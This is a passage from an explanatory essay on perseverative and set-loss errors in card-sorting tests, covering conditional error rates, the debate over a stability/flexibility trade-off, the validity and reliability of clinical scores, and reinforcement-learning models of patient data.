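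A later wave, the P3b, normally shrinks when a person changes rule and then grows again over the next few cards. On perseverative errors it stayed large, much as it does late in a series when there is no need to change, which would be expected if the person had not updated the rule. The slow recovery after a successful change might also mean that people hold a new rule weakly at first, which would fit the frequent set losses at that stage. But researchers disagree about what the P3b represents, so this is only a possibility.

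The study supports treating random and perseverative errors separately, but it is weaker evidence about patients. Barceló assumed that a healthy person's occasional errors come from brief faults in the same mechanisms that injury or illness disrupts, and the recordings don't test that assumption. He also inferred that random errors arise deeper in the brain than perseverative ones, but scalp recordings are weak evidence for this, and he wanted brain imaging to confirm it.

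### Counting chances as well as errors

On the feedback definitions, a person can make a perseverative error only after hearing "wrong" and a set-loss error only after hearing "right". A fair comparison therefore divides each count by the number of chances to make that error:

$$\text{perseverative error rate} = \frac{\text{perseverative errors}}{\text{sorts after "wrong"}}$$

$$\text{set-loss rate} = \frac{\text{set-loss errors}}{\text{sorts after "right"}}$$

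These are conditional error rates, because each one measures how often an error occurs given the feedback just before it. Here are two invented people who each sort 60 cards:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts after "wrong" | 20 | 20 |
| Sorts after "right" | 40 | 40 |
| Perseverative errors | 10 | 2 |
| Set-loss errors | 2 | 10 |
| Other errors | 8 | 8 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |
| Perseverative error rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
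| Set-loss rate | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Person A and Person B make the same total number of errors, but mostly of different kinds. Person A repeats a rejected rule half the time but almost never abandons one that works. Person B nearly always gives up a rejected rule but abandons a correct one a quarter of the time.

The "other" errors include efficient errors and the unavoidable error after each silent rule change. This error follows "right" feedback, but it isn't a set loss because the person has kept to the rule. Caso and Cooper describe another type, the integration error, in which a person changes rule after "wrong" but picks one that earlier feedback had excluded. For example, someone might try colour, then number, hear "wrong" both times, and go back to colour.

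The classification of this last case depends on how a perseverative error is defined. Caso and Cooper define it as a wrong sort, made after negative feedback, that fits the previously successful rule. If that rule was colour, the return to colour meets both definitions. To avoid counting it twice, the table treats a sort as perseverative only if the person repeats the rule that has just failed.

Dividing errors by opportunities matters most when people differ in how often they hear "wrong". If two people each make six perseverative errors, one in 12 opportunities and the other in 30, their rates are 0.50 and 0.20.

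The two rates together can also reveal guessing. Someone who picks one of the three rules at random for every card will repeat a rejected rule about a third of the time and abandon a correct one about two-thirds of the time. Their perseverative error rate would be 0.33, more than three times Person B's, even though they aren't clinging to a rule. The guesser can be identified because they stay with a rule about a third of the time whether the examiner says "right" or "wrong". Person B is using the feedback, since they stay with a rule 75% of the time after "right" and 10% of the time after "wrong".

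Conditional rates can also miss lapses, because a person who drops a rule just as the examiner changes it may then choose correctly. Short tests make the rates imprecise. Person B's two perseverative errors in 20 chances are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, even if each sort is independent of the others.

A high set-loss rate also does not show why someone loses the rule. Caso and Cooper suggest that the person may have forgotten it, or may have stopped responding to "right" as a reward. Their computer model of the task adds a third possibility, that features of the card trigger the response, which would be a form of capture. The same set-loss score could therefore come from a failure of memory, motivation or selection.

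### Both errors in the same person

The example was constructed so that Person A and Person B show opposite patterns, but one person can have high rates of both errors, because perseverative errors follow "wrong" and set-loss errors follow "right". A hypothetical Person C might sort 30 cards after "wrong" and 30 after "right", and make 12 perseverative errors, 8 set-loss errors and 10 others. Person C's perseverative rate would be 0.40 and set-loss rate 0.27, both higher than Person B's.

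Parkinson's disease seems to produce a similar combination. The patients whose results Caso and Cooper modelled took the Madrid version of the test and made more perseverative and set-loss errors than healthy people of the same age. They did not make more integration errors, so the disease had not raised every kind of error. Brain recordings from the patients and controls also linked the two kinds of error to different signals. People with a weaker P3a, a wave associated with turning attention to something new, tended to make more perseverative errors. Those with a weaker sustained response over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, tended to make more set-loss errors.

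These are group results, as are those for the six stroke patients. Some patients in each group could have been perseverating while others kept losing the rule. Researchers would need to report both rates for each patient to exclude that possibility.

There is a plausible reason why one person might make both errors. Nyhus and Barceló describe an experiment with 16 people in which unfamiliar, irrelevant sounds produced brain responses similar to those for familiar tones that signaled a rule change. They suggest that a single network, spanning the front and back of the brain, handles both kinds of event. If damage made that network unreliable, a person might miss a real signal to change rules and then, a few cards later, change rules because of something irrelevant.

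A reasoning trace could also contain both failures. In the seating trace, the model never checks its answer against the takings. If it had calculated that 20 adults and 20 children would pay £260, and had still kept two adults in every row, it would have abandoned a good method and then persisted with a bad one. The first mistake would be scattered and the second perseverative, so a monitor that allowed only one label per trace would have to omit one.

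## Whether perseveration and distractibility are opposite ends of one scale

A person who clings to rejected rules and also abandons good ones is hard to place on a line running from rigid to distractible. Many psychologists nevertheless think there is such a line. Their argument has three steps:

1. People need to shield a current goal from distraction, and they also need to replace it when circumstances change.
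2. One control setting governs both.
3. Whatever makes people less perseverative therefore makes them more distractible, and the reverse.

Psychologists use "cognitive stability" to mean shielding a goal from distraction and "cognitive flexibility" to mean replacing it with a new one. People need both. Someone reading in a café should ignore the conversation at the next table but not the fire alarm. Researchers disagree about whether the two are opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one means less of the other.

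*How Positive Affect Modulates Cognitive Control* (Dreisbach and Goschke, 2004) suggests that the setting could be a threshold that new information must exceed to enter working memory. If the reader's threshold is low, the alarm gets through but so does the conversation. If it is high, the reader can concentrate on the chapter but may be slow to respond to the alarm. *Stability and flexibility in cognitive control* describes the same idea as a landscape in which each goal is a basin. A deep basin keeps a goal in place when something disturbs it, but also makes it harder to switch to another goal.

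### The colour-switching task

Dreisbach and Goschke designed a task to measure the benefit and the cost of flexibility separately. In some blocks, each trial showed two letters in different colours, and participants responded only to the letter in the target colour, pressing the left key for a consonant and the right key for a vowel. Other blocks used digits, with one key for even and the other for odd. On incompatible trials, the two characters called for different keys, so attending to the wrong one would interfere with the response.

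After 40 trials, a message on the screen announced a new target colour, and 20 more trials followed. If the target had been red and the distractor blue, the change took one of two forms:

| | Before the change | Perseveration condition | Learned-irrelevance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to | Red | Yellow (new) | Blue (previously ignored) |
| Ignore | Blue | Red (previous target) | Yellow (new) |

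The switch cost is the average response time on the first five trials after the change minus the average on the last five before it. A large switch cost in the perseveration condition suggests that the old target colour still attracts attention. In the learned-irrelevance condition, the switch cost could arise because the person has trouble attending to a colour they have been ignoring, or because the new distractor attracts their attention.

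The design resembles the one Owen and colleagues used with frontal and Parkinson's patients, but here the participants were healthy and learned the new rule from the message. They made errors on only 2% to 4% of trials. "Perseveration" in this task therefore means responding a fraction of a second late, which is far milder than sorting card after card by a rejected rule.

In the first experiment, 18 students did the task without any attempt to influence their feelings. In the second, 32 students saw a picture for a quarter of a second before every trial. Half of them saw pleasant pictures and half saw neutral ones. A third experiment showed unpleasant pictures to 17 other students. The published test statistics imply the following average switch costs on incompatible trials, in milliseconds:

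| Pictures | Participants | Perseveration condition | Learned-irrelevance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 | 115 |
| Neutral | 16 | 112 | 71 |
| Pleasant | 16 | No reliable cost | 190 |
| Unpleasant | 17 | 97 | 67 |

Pleasant pictures nearly eliminated one cost and more than doubled the other. Unpleasant pictures, which were about as arousing as the pleasant ones, gave results close to those for neutral pictures. Arousal therefore probably doesn't explain the effect, though the pleasant and unpleasant pictures were tested in separate experiments.

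The learned-irrelevance cost rose only on incompatible trials, which limits the result. The students' ratings of their own mood also did not change during the second experiment, so the finding concerns brief reactions to pictures and may not apply to people who are in a good mood.

### Attraction to novelty

As in Owen's design, an attraction to anything new would help in the perseveration condition and hurt in the learned-irrelevance condition. Dreisbach and Goschke explain their results by this attraction and see it as how pleasant feelings shift the balance between stability and flexibility.

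In *Does cognitive control have a general stability/flexibility tradeoff problem?*, Mayr and Grätz (2024) use the same explanation as an objection. Both costs may reflect a single bias towards novelty, rather than separately measuring flexibility and stability. If so, the design of the task produces the trade-off.

Dreisbach and Goschke also considered whether pleasant pictures made people suppress the distractor more strongly, making its colour harder to respond to later. But stronger suppression should also have reduced interference from the distractor before the change, and the pleasant pictures did not reduce it. They propose a further test, which they credit to Mayr, where both colours are new after the change, so novelty would draw attention equally to the target and the distractor.

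The experiment is good evidence that pleasant pictures draw attention to new things. It is much weaker evidence about whether someone who switches easily between two familiar tasks must also be bad at ignoring familiar distractions. The card test is closer to this second case because its three rules soon become familiar.

### Desire, dopamine and blinking

*Positive Affect and Cognitive Control*, a later paper, reports that the effect of pleasure on flexibility depends on approach motivation, the urge to go and get something. Contentment after a meal involves little of it, whereas seeing a dessert while hungry may involve a lot. In a set-shifting task, pleasant states with low approach motivation made people more flexible and more distractible, as in the earlier study. Pleasant states with high approach motivation increased perseverance and reduced distractibility.

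This is some of the better evidence for a trade-off, because the two measures again moved in opposite directions when the manipulation changed. It does not identify the setting responsible, because strong desire might raise a general threshold for new information, or it might just make people less interested in novelty.

Dreisbach and Goschke suspect that the setting depends on dopamine. Unexpected rewards release dopamine in animals, and pleasant pictures may act as small rewards. They describe two theories of how dopamine acts. Braver and Cohen propose that a brief burst of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex opens a gate that lets new information into working memory. Related work suggests that a steadily raised level instead helps people keep information already there. Ashby and colleagues propose that dopamine supports working memory in the prefrontal cortex and flexible switching in the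 anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

Both theories can explain why pleasant pictures helped people switch, but neither reduces dopamine's effects to a single scale from stable to flexible. Dopamine bursts and steady dopamine levels might vary separately, and so might the dopamine supplies to two brain regions. A person could then have trouble both holding a rule and changing it.

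The picture experiments did not measure dopamine. Dreisbach, Müller and colleagues (2005), in *Dopamine and Cognitive Control*, used resting blink rate as an indirect marker of dopamine, since drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors increase blinking in primates and people with Parkinson's disease blink less. They recruited 72 students, analysed data from 64 and divided these into fast and slow blinkers. Fast blinkers were more flexible and less stable on the colour task. Variants of two dopamine-related genes had no overall effect, although the blink-rate pattern was stronger in people with one combination of the variants.

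Mayr and Grätz think studies of this kind are probably the strongest evidence that some people trade flexibility for stability and others do the reverse. But the studies use the colour task, so differences in how strongly people are attracted to novelty could again explain the result.

The Parkinson's patients in Owen's study don't fit the one-scale view well. Dreisbach and Goschke cite them because those taking L-dopa no longer perseverated. If perseveration and distractibility were opposite ends of one scale, the drug should have made learned irrelevance worse, but unmedicated patients also had trouble with it. Patients weren't randomly assigned to take the drug, so this is only weak evidence against a single scale.

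### Changing one without the other

Cued task-switching experiments avoid new stimuli. A signal before each trial indicates which of two familiar tasks to perform. A red triangle, for example, might require the left key in the colour task and the right key in the shape task. People are slower or less accurate when the task changes between trials, and this switch cost is the usual measure of flexibility. They also do worse when the two tasks require different keys than when they require the same one. This difference, the congruency effect, is the usual measure of stability because it shows how much the task they should be ignoring interferes.

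Researchers can separately vary how often the task changes and how often the two tasks call for different keys. Frequent task changes encourage people to stay ready to switch, while frequent key conflicts encourage them to shield the current task. If one setting governs both readiness and shielding, frequent changes should reduce the switch cost and increase the congruency effect, and frequent conflicts should do the reverse.

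*Behavioral and Computational Mechanisms of Independent Cognitive Stability and Flexibility Adaptation* (Geddert, 2024) reports three experiments in which people adjusted stability and flexibility independently. *Contextual control demands determine whether stability and flexibility trade off* (Geddert and Egner, 2024) reanalyses data the pair published in 2022 and adds an experiment that controlled for the influence of immediately preceding trials. Both the old and new data supported independent adjustment.

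Trade-offs still appeared in some blocks. Geddert and Egner measured them by checking whether the effect of conflict between the tasks differed between trials where the task changed and trials where it repeated. A trade-off tended to appear when a block encouraged only stability or only flexibility, and not when it encouraged both or neither. Their explanation is that control takes effort, so people use less of whichever kind they don't need, even though they could maintain both.

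The conflict between the two views also shows up in mathematical models. *Control dilemma* (2023) found that people became more stable and less flexible as the proportion of distractors rose, and that a model with one shared parameter fitted the data better than its rival. Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference*, reached the opposite conclusion from two task-switching datasets. They compared four models:

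| Model | Relation between stability and flexibility | Reproduced the main patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, strict | Any gain in one is a loss in the other | No |
| One dimension, general | Allows a direct trade-off but does not force one | No |
| Two dimensions, strict | Fully independent | Yes |
| Two dimensions, unrestricted | Separate, but able to affect each other | Yes, with the best predictions |

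The comparison is evidence against a single scale, since even the more permissive one-dimensional model failed. It is also evidence against complete independence, because in the best model stability and flexibility could trade off in ways that depended on the person and the situation.

### Trade-offs at different levels

Mayr and Grätz describe an eye-tracking study whose data could support both views. Participants switched between two tasks while a camera recorded whether they looked at objects that mattered only for the other task. In blocks with frequent switches, the switch cost fell and interference between the tasks rose, as a trade-off predicts. From trial to trial, however, people switched better when they kept their eyes off the irrelevant objects.

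A trade-off between conditions therefore doesn't guarantee a trade-off from moment to moment, and neither guarantees one between people. When researchers measure stability and flexibility with separate tests, the scores are usually either positively correlated or unrelated. Mayr and Grätz caution that this does not rule out a trade-off. People who are good at one mental test tend to be good at most others, and that general advantage could hide a smaller opposing effect.

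They argue that many trade-offs arise from particular memories rather than from a general mode of control. One series of experiments used brain recordings to estimate how strongly a person had bound together a rule, an object and a response. Stronger binding went with faster responses, but also made it harder to stop the action or to reuse only part of the combination on the next trial. By contrast, a stronger representation of the rule alone sped up the current response without making the next one less flexible. Commitment to one specific action can therefore reduce flexibility even in a person with no general tendency to perseverate.

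The experiments on independent control may also have missed a trade-off because they relied on the congruency effect. Moretti and Koch (2025), in *Task-control adaptation in task switching*, distinguish conflict over which task to do from conflict over which key to press. A red triangle can bring both tasks to mind even if they call for the same key, and the congruency effect does not measure that interference. Moretti and Koch measure it by comparing such a stimulus with one that permits only one task, such as a transparent triangle. Frequent switching might weaken people's protection against the wrong task without changing the congruency effect.

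Recent attempts to make people more focused or more flexible have not settled the question. *Balancing Act* describes two experiments in which people were told either to focus on the current task or to switch flexibly, and earned money depending on how well they complied. They adjusted their flexibility but not their stability, whereas both should have changed if a single setting controlled them. Bartossek, summarising research at TU Dresden on similar shifts in control, reports mixed results that partly support a trade-off.

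Held, Goris and Braem (2026), in *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability*, used rewards instead. Participants switched between judging whether a word named something living and whether it named something larger than a basketball. In some blocks, correct responses usually earned more points after a task switch, and in others after a repetition. The researchers had predicted that rewarding switches would increase interference between the tasks, but it did not. This is weak evidence against a trade-off because the rewards may not have changed people's readiness to switch much. They affected how often people chose to switch in the first half of the session, but not over the whole session.

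The same study found differences between people that look more like a trade-off. The 67 participants with an autism diagnosis showed less interference between tasks than the 351 in the comparison group. In a separate analysis of people without a diagnosis, those with more autistic traits had larger switch costs. Held and colleagues interpret the two findings together as greater stability at the expense of flexibility. But neither analysis found a significant difference in both interference and switch costs. Both findings were also exploratory and based on accuracy, and the autistic group responded more slowly overall, which may have helped them avoid errors.

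### One threshold or two measurements

Patients with frontal damage seem to be the clearest counterexample to a single scale. In Barceló and Knight's study, stroke patients made more perseverative errors and more random errors than healthy people. Dreisbach and Goschke themselves note that prefrontal patients can be both perseverative and distractible. Some show utilization behaviour, in which seeing a common object triggers a well-practised action they did not intend.

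A supporter of the single-scale view could reply that these patients' threshold for dropping a rule fluctuates, so they perseverate when it is too high and lose the correct rule when it is too low. This can be tested, because the two errors should then come at different times. A patient who readily drops good rules during one stretch of cards should also readily drop bad ones in that stretch. If both error rates are high in the same stretch, a fluctuating threshold is not enough to explain them.

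A simple threshold model shows what the two views predict. Suppose the brain gives every event a strength as a reason to change course. Real reasons are stronger on average than false ones, by a gap $d$, but the two overlap. The person changes course when the strength exceeds a threshold $c$. If the strengths follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and false reasons average zero, then:

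$$\text{missed changes} = \Phi(c-d) \qquad\qquad \text{false changes} = 1-\Phi(c)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A missed change corresponds to perseveration and a false change to distraction. The numbers below are invented:

| Person | Gap $d$ | Threshold $c$ | Missed changes | False changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| A, with a higher threshold | 2 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
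| A, with a lower threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |

On the one-scale view, everyone has the same gap and only the threshold varies. Either error rate would then predict the other, so anyone who missed 31% of real changes would have a 7% rate of false changes. Reducing one kind of error would also increase the other by a predictable amount. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 would cut missed changes from 31% to 16% and raise false changes from 7% to 16%.

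Person B breaks that rule, missing as many changes as A does with the higher threshold but making more than four times as many false ones. No threshold can make B as accurate as A on both measures, because B is worse at telling real reasons to change from false ones. Mayr and Grätz suggest that people might differ in this respect because some store tasks in memory more distinctly than others. Distinct tasks would interfere less with one another and be easier to find when switching, which would improve both stability and flexibility.

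The human evidence fits a model with two dimensions better than one with a single scale. Still, if a person's ability to tell good reasons to change from bad ones stays the same, lowering their threshold for changing makes them miss fewer good reasons but change more often without one. Any evaluation of a system should therefore record both how often it misses a good reason to change and how often it changes without one, because neither rate can be inferred from the other.

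## How the clinical scores were validated, and where they fell short

The perseverative error rate and the set-loss rate both count things a person did. Calling that person perseverative or distractible also makes a claim about the cause. Someone who repeats a rejected rule half the time may be unable to stop using it, but may also have misunderstood the feedback or stopped trying. Psychologists have had a method for testing such claims since the 1950s, and card-sorting scores have had mixed results when tested this way.

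### What makes a score valid

Rigidity is not directly observable, so nobody can check a rigidity score against it. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking such scores against a theory instead. A theory of rigidity predicts who should score high, what should change the score, and which other scores should rise with it. Each prediction that comes true is evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the score may measure something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be flawed.

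Four years later, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two questionnaires may give similar results just because both are questionnaires. They recommended measuring several traits by several methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method. If a perseveration score from card sorting correlated at 0.7 with the set-loss score from the same cards, but at only 0.2 with a perseveration score from a drawing task, the card score would mostly reflect how well people sort cards.

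These ideas suggest five tests for any score:

1. Groups that should differ on it do differ, in the predicted direction.
2. Different methods of measuring the same thing agree.
3. The score is distinct from scores for other things.
4. It is reliable, so that it doesn't change much by chance.
5. It predicts something useful, such as which remedy will work.

### Frontal damage as a test case

The best-known prediction about card sorting comes from Milner's work and is that people with frontal damage will make more perseverative errors than others. *Toward a Computational Neuropsychology of Cognitive Flexibility* (Steinke and Kopp, 2020) cites two meta-analyses that support this prediction, with effects of $d = 0.32$ and $d = 0.97$. Here $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen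 frontal patient would make more perseverative errors than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group 59% of the time at the lower figure and 75% at the higher one.

Individual studies disagree more sharply. These are seven of those that Nyhus and Barceló reviewed:

| Year | Frontal patients | Comparison patients | Perseverative errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 43 | 48 non-frontal | More with frontal damage |
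| 1976 | 25 | 28 non-frontal | More with frontal damage |
| 1991 | 49 | 24 non-frontal | No difference |
| 1993 | 18 | 16 hippocampal, 13 temporal | More with hippocampal damage |
| 1993 | 29 | 14 non-frontal | No difference |
| 1996 | 59 | 54 non-frontal | No difference |
| 1999 | 62 | 188 non-frontal | Raised in both groups |

Studies this small can easily miss a small effect. If the true difference were 0.32, the 1991 study had only about a 25% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, and the 1996 study about 40%, so their results are compatible with the lower meta-analytic figure. The hippocampal result is harder to reconcile with that figure because the difference was in the opposite direction, though the groups were very small.

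A small average difference is of little use for diagnosing one patient. In the 1991 study, card sorting put 62% of patients in the right group. This is about what we would expect from the meta-analyses. With two groups of equal size and a cutoff halfway between their averages, the two effects correspond to 56% and 69% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

Perseverative errors are also common in people whose main problem is not frontal damage. Steinke and Kopp list raised rates in Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, Tourette syndrome, primary dystonia (a movement disorder) and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. They also list psychiatric conditions: attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, eating disorders, major depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some of the listed conditions affect the frontal lobes too, so the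 list doesn't prove that perseveration can arise without frontal problems. But because the errors are common in so many conditions, a high score does little to identify which one a person has.

Nyhus and Barceló concluded in 2009 that card-sorting scores are not "either valid or specific markers of prefrontal executive function". Scans of healthy people sorting cards support this conclusion, showing activity across frontal, parietal, temporal and visual areas and in structures below the cortex. They argue that the search for an anatomically pure frontal test was mistaken from the start, because changing a rule depends on a network of brain regions. They still think that an intact dorsolateral prefrontal cortex may be necessary for shifting set, and that simple changes to the test could make its scores more valid.

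Their verdict concerns card sorting as a measure of frontal function. A score can fail to locate damage and still describe behaviour accurately. The 1991 study concluded that the test was unsuitable for locating frontal damage but useful for identifying perseverative tendencies.

### Agreement with other measures

The rules for scoring perseveration can change a result. Nyhus and Barceló report that in a 1998 study of six patients with damage to both frontal lobes, the findings varied with the scoring criteria. This is a bad sign for the second test, because the different scores came from the same people sorting the same cards.

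It is also unclear how well paper and computer versions agree. Steinke, Lange and Kopp (2020), in *Parallel model-based and model-free reinforcement learning for card sorting performance*, describe earlier comparisons as inconclusive, but they did find one pattern in both formats. On the computer version, where people choose a pile by pressing a key, 375 young volunteers were less likely to repeat a rejected rule if doing so also meant repeating the key press that had just been marked wrong. The same pattern had already appeared in 112 patients using real cards. The two versions therefore seem to involve some of the same learning, but since different people took them, the result doesn't show that someone who perseverates on one will perseverate on the other.

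Better evidence comes from a 2000 study by Akira Miyake and colleagues. They gave 137 students a card-sorting test and a set of simpler tasks, and used the simpler tasks to estimate three abilities: shifting between tasks, updating memory and holding back automatic responses. Shifting was the best predictor of perseverative errors in card sorting. This suggests that the perseverative error score is somewhat related to the ability it is supposed to reflect, at least in healthy students.

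### One ability or several

Researchers have used factor analysis to find out how many separate things the card-sorting scores measure. They look for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. According to Steinke and Kopp, studies of the card test consistently find one general factor but disagree about how many others there are.

The general factor may partly result from how the test is scored. A single perseverative error also adds to the total error count and breaks the run of correct sorts needed to complete a category. One card therefore worsens three scores, so they would correlate even if the abilities behind them were unrelated. The conditional error rates avoid some of this overlap, because one uses only cards that follow "wrong" feedback and the other only cards that follow "right" feedback.

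A more serious problem is that card-sorting scores are hard to separate from general intelligence. In 2010, María Roca and colleagues compared patients with frontal lobe damage to healthy people. Once the groups were matched for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the patients no longer had a deficit on the card test. Their poor scores could therefore have come from a general loss of problem-solving ability, with no separate fault in shifting rules. Their perseverative errors are still real, but this finding weakens the case that the errors have a specific cause.

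### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that doesn't come from measurement error:

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

Here $\sigma_e^2$ is the error variance and $\sigma_x^2$ is the total variance of the scores. Kopp and colleagues use this formula to show that reliability depends on who takes the test. With an error variance of 10, reliability is 0.50 in a group whose scores have a variance of 20, but 0.90 in a group with a variance of 100, even though the test is equally accurate in both. They therefore doubted that the low reliability found in healthy volunteers applied to patients, and measured reliability in 146 neurological inpatients.

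Most earlier studies of the scores used test-retest reliability, which compares two sittings. Later work used split-half reliability, which divides one sitting into two sets of cards and checks whether people who do badly on one set also do badly on the other. *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Steinke, Kopp and Lange, 2021) then applied the split-half method to a computer version. The figures for the standard version come from its 1993 manual, as quoted in *Case report*, an article about a patient with extreme anorexia.

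| Sample and version | Method | Perseverative errors | Set-loss or non-perseverative errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 healthy volunteers, modified version | Retest | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Standard version, 1993 manual | Retest after about a month | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Neurological inpatients, modified version | Split-half | 0.90 or more | Below 0.90 |
| 375 young volunteers, computer version | Split-half | Above 0.90 | Above 0.90 |

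Kopp and colleagues cite a textbook that treats a reliability of 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals. The lower figures leave a lot of doubt about any one person's score. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, a reliability of 0.52 gives a standard error of 10.4, so a 95% range extends about 20 points either side of the score. Low reliability also limits agreement with other measures. Two scores that each have a reliability of 0.52 would be expected to correlate at no more than 0.52, even if they measured the same thing.

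Differences between patients and healthy people can't fully explain the table, because the young volunteers also produced high figures. The length of their test probably helped, since they sorted an average of 168 cards, compared with 48 in the modified version. The retest figures may also be low because people have to discover the first time that there are three rules and that the rule can change, and they may remember this the second time. A score can therefore be consistent within one sitting but poorly predict how the person will do next month.

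Kopp and colleagues also found a reliability of at least 0.90 among inpatients for the number of categories completed, but this figure is high partly because of how they scored it. They gave a sixth of a point to each card in a completed run of six. If the test is split into odd- and even-numbered cards, each run adds three cards to each half, so both halves get the same score. Random splits weaken this built-in agreement without removing it. The perseverative error score doesn't have this problem.

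### One error, several causes

Steinke and Kopp show how two different faults can lead to the same mistake. Suppose two people each sort a card by number and hear "wrong". One remembers using number but fails to change their mind about it. The other responds sensibly to the feedback but misremembers having used colour, so they rule out colour and may well choose number again. If both sort the next card by number, each is scored one perseverative error.

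A clinical score can depend on several processes, so the same bad score can have different causes. This problem is called process impurity. Barack and Platt (2016), in *Neurocomputational Nosology*, suggest another possible cause. People may keep track of how often their choices succeed, and those who do this badly would be slow to notice that a rule had stopped working, even if they had no trouble letting go of rules. *It's about time*, a paper about cancer survivors, describes a practical consequence. Some seem to compensate for their difficulties by taking longer, but an impure test can't show which difficulty the extra time helps with.

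Process impurity would explain why so many disorders raise the same score. A possible remedy is to build a mathematical model of the separate processes and estimate each one from a person's card-by-card choices. Caso and Cooper's network model can reproduce the errors of a patient group, but Steinke and Kopp argue that such networks have too many adjustable quantities to estimate for one person. They prefer a smaller model from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from reward and punishment.

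### Learning about rules and learning about keys

In Steinke and Kopp's parallel reinforcement-learning model, a person learns two things from each "right" or "wrong": how good the rule is, and how good the key is that they pressed. Every rule has a value $Q$, which is high if the person expects it to earn a "right". After each card, the model updates the value of the rule just used in three steps:

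$$Q' = \gamma Q \qquad\qquad \delta = r - Q' \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{new}} = Q' + \alpha\,\delta$$

The retention rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old value that carries over from one card to the next. The feedback $r$ is 1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and the prediction error $\delta$ is the gap between the feedback and what the person expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the value moves to close that gap, and it can differ after "right" and "wrong". The values of rules that the person didn't use are only multiplied by $\gamma$.

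The four keys have values of their own, which follow the same equations with separate retention and learning rates. To predict the next response, the model adds the value of each key to the value of the rule it would follow on that card. It then converts the totals into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{Q_v/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/\tau}}$$

Here $Q_v$ is the total for key $v$. When $\tau$ is small, the person almost always presses the key with the highest total, and as $\tau$ grows, they respond more haphazardly. Steinke and Kopp call $\tau$ the "inverse temperature", so in their papers a higher inverse temperature means more haphazard responding. Most other researchers use that name for $1/\tau$, so a higher value means less haphazard responding.

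A worked example shows how the parameters affect the two errors. *A Computational Study of Executive Dysfunction in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Steinke, Lange and colleagues, 2020) reports median rule-learning rates of 0.48 after "right" and 0.06 after "wrong". Its healthy participants had a median retention rate of 0.01 and a $\tau$ of 0.15. Suppose the current rule has a value of 0.5 and the others are at zero. After a "wrong", retention shrinks 0.5 to 0.005, the prediction error is −1.005, and the new value is about −0.055. If we ignore what the person has learned about keys, they would repeat the rule 26% of the time.

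The patients with ALS had a median retention rate of 0.19. At that rate, 0.5 shrinks only to 0.095 and the new value is 0.029, still above the alternatives. The chance of repeating the rejected rule rises to 38%. The same calculation gives these results for other changes:

| Parameters | Repeats the rule after "wrong" | Drops the rule after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy medians | 26% | 7% |
| Retention raised to 0.19 | 38% | 6% |
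| No learning from "wrong" | 34% | 7% |
| $\tau$ raised to 0.19 | 27% | 14% |
| Retention and $\tau$ both raised to 0.19 | 37% | 11% |

Holding on to old values and failing to learn from being told "wrong" are different faults, but they produce nearly the same pair of error rates. With 60 chances to perseverate, a person's rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, too large to distinguish 38% from 34%. Both error rates are higher in the last row than in the first, which shows another way one person could both perseverate and be prone to losing the rule.

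### How well the model fits

Steinke, Lange and Kopp tested the model on the 375 young volunteers. They compared two versions of it, one with an extra parameter for the relative weight of rules and keys, with two other models. One of these learned only about rules. The other was the attentional-updating model, until then the leading account, in which feedback moves attention from one rule to another.

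The researchers fitted each model to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. A model's predictive score is the sum of the log probabilities it assigned to people's actual choices.

| Model | Parameters | Points behind the best score | Share of people it fitted best | Reproduces the effect of repeating a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and keys, weighted | 8 | 0 | 56% | Yes |
| Rules and keys, unweighted | 7 | 161 | 15% | Yes |
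| Rules only | 4 | 301 | 26% | No |
| Attentional updating | 4 | 2,857 | 3% | No |

The rules-only model's large lead over the models below it is good evidence for reinforcement learning over attentional updating. The evidence that people also learn about keys is weaker. The best model beat the rules-only model by 301 points over about 63,000 choices, which means it gave each choice a probability only about half a per cent higher, in relative terms. Both models with keys reproduced the tendency to avoid a key that had just earned a "wrong", which the simpler models could not do. But the researchers had added the keys to explain that tendency, so reproducing it is weaker evidence than predicting something new.

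Steinke and colleagues also used the best-fitting version to simulate people with known parameters, but they could not reliably recover those parameters from the simulated choices. The unweighted version passed this check, so they recommended it for studying individual differences, although it beat the rules-only model for only 53% of the volunteers.

### Parkinson's disease and ALS

Steinke, Lange and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Modeling for Neuropsychological Assessment of Bradyphrenia in Parkinson’s Disease*, applied the unweighted version to 16 patients and 34 healthy people. They had recruited 44 patients, but half of those took the test only once and so could not be compared with and without medication. The ALS study had 18 patients and 21 healthy participants. Neither study found evidence that patients made more errors than their comparison group, yet some of the fitted parameters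 differed:

| Compared with healthy people | Parkinson's disease | ALS |
|---|---|---|
| Perseverative and set-loss rates | No evidence of a difference | No evidence of a difference |
| Retention of rule values | Higher | Higher |
| Retention of key values | Lower | No clear difference |
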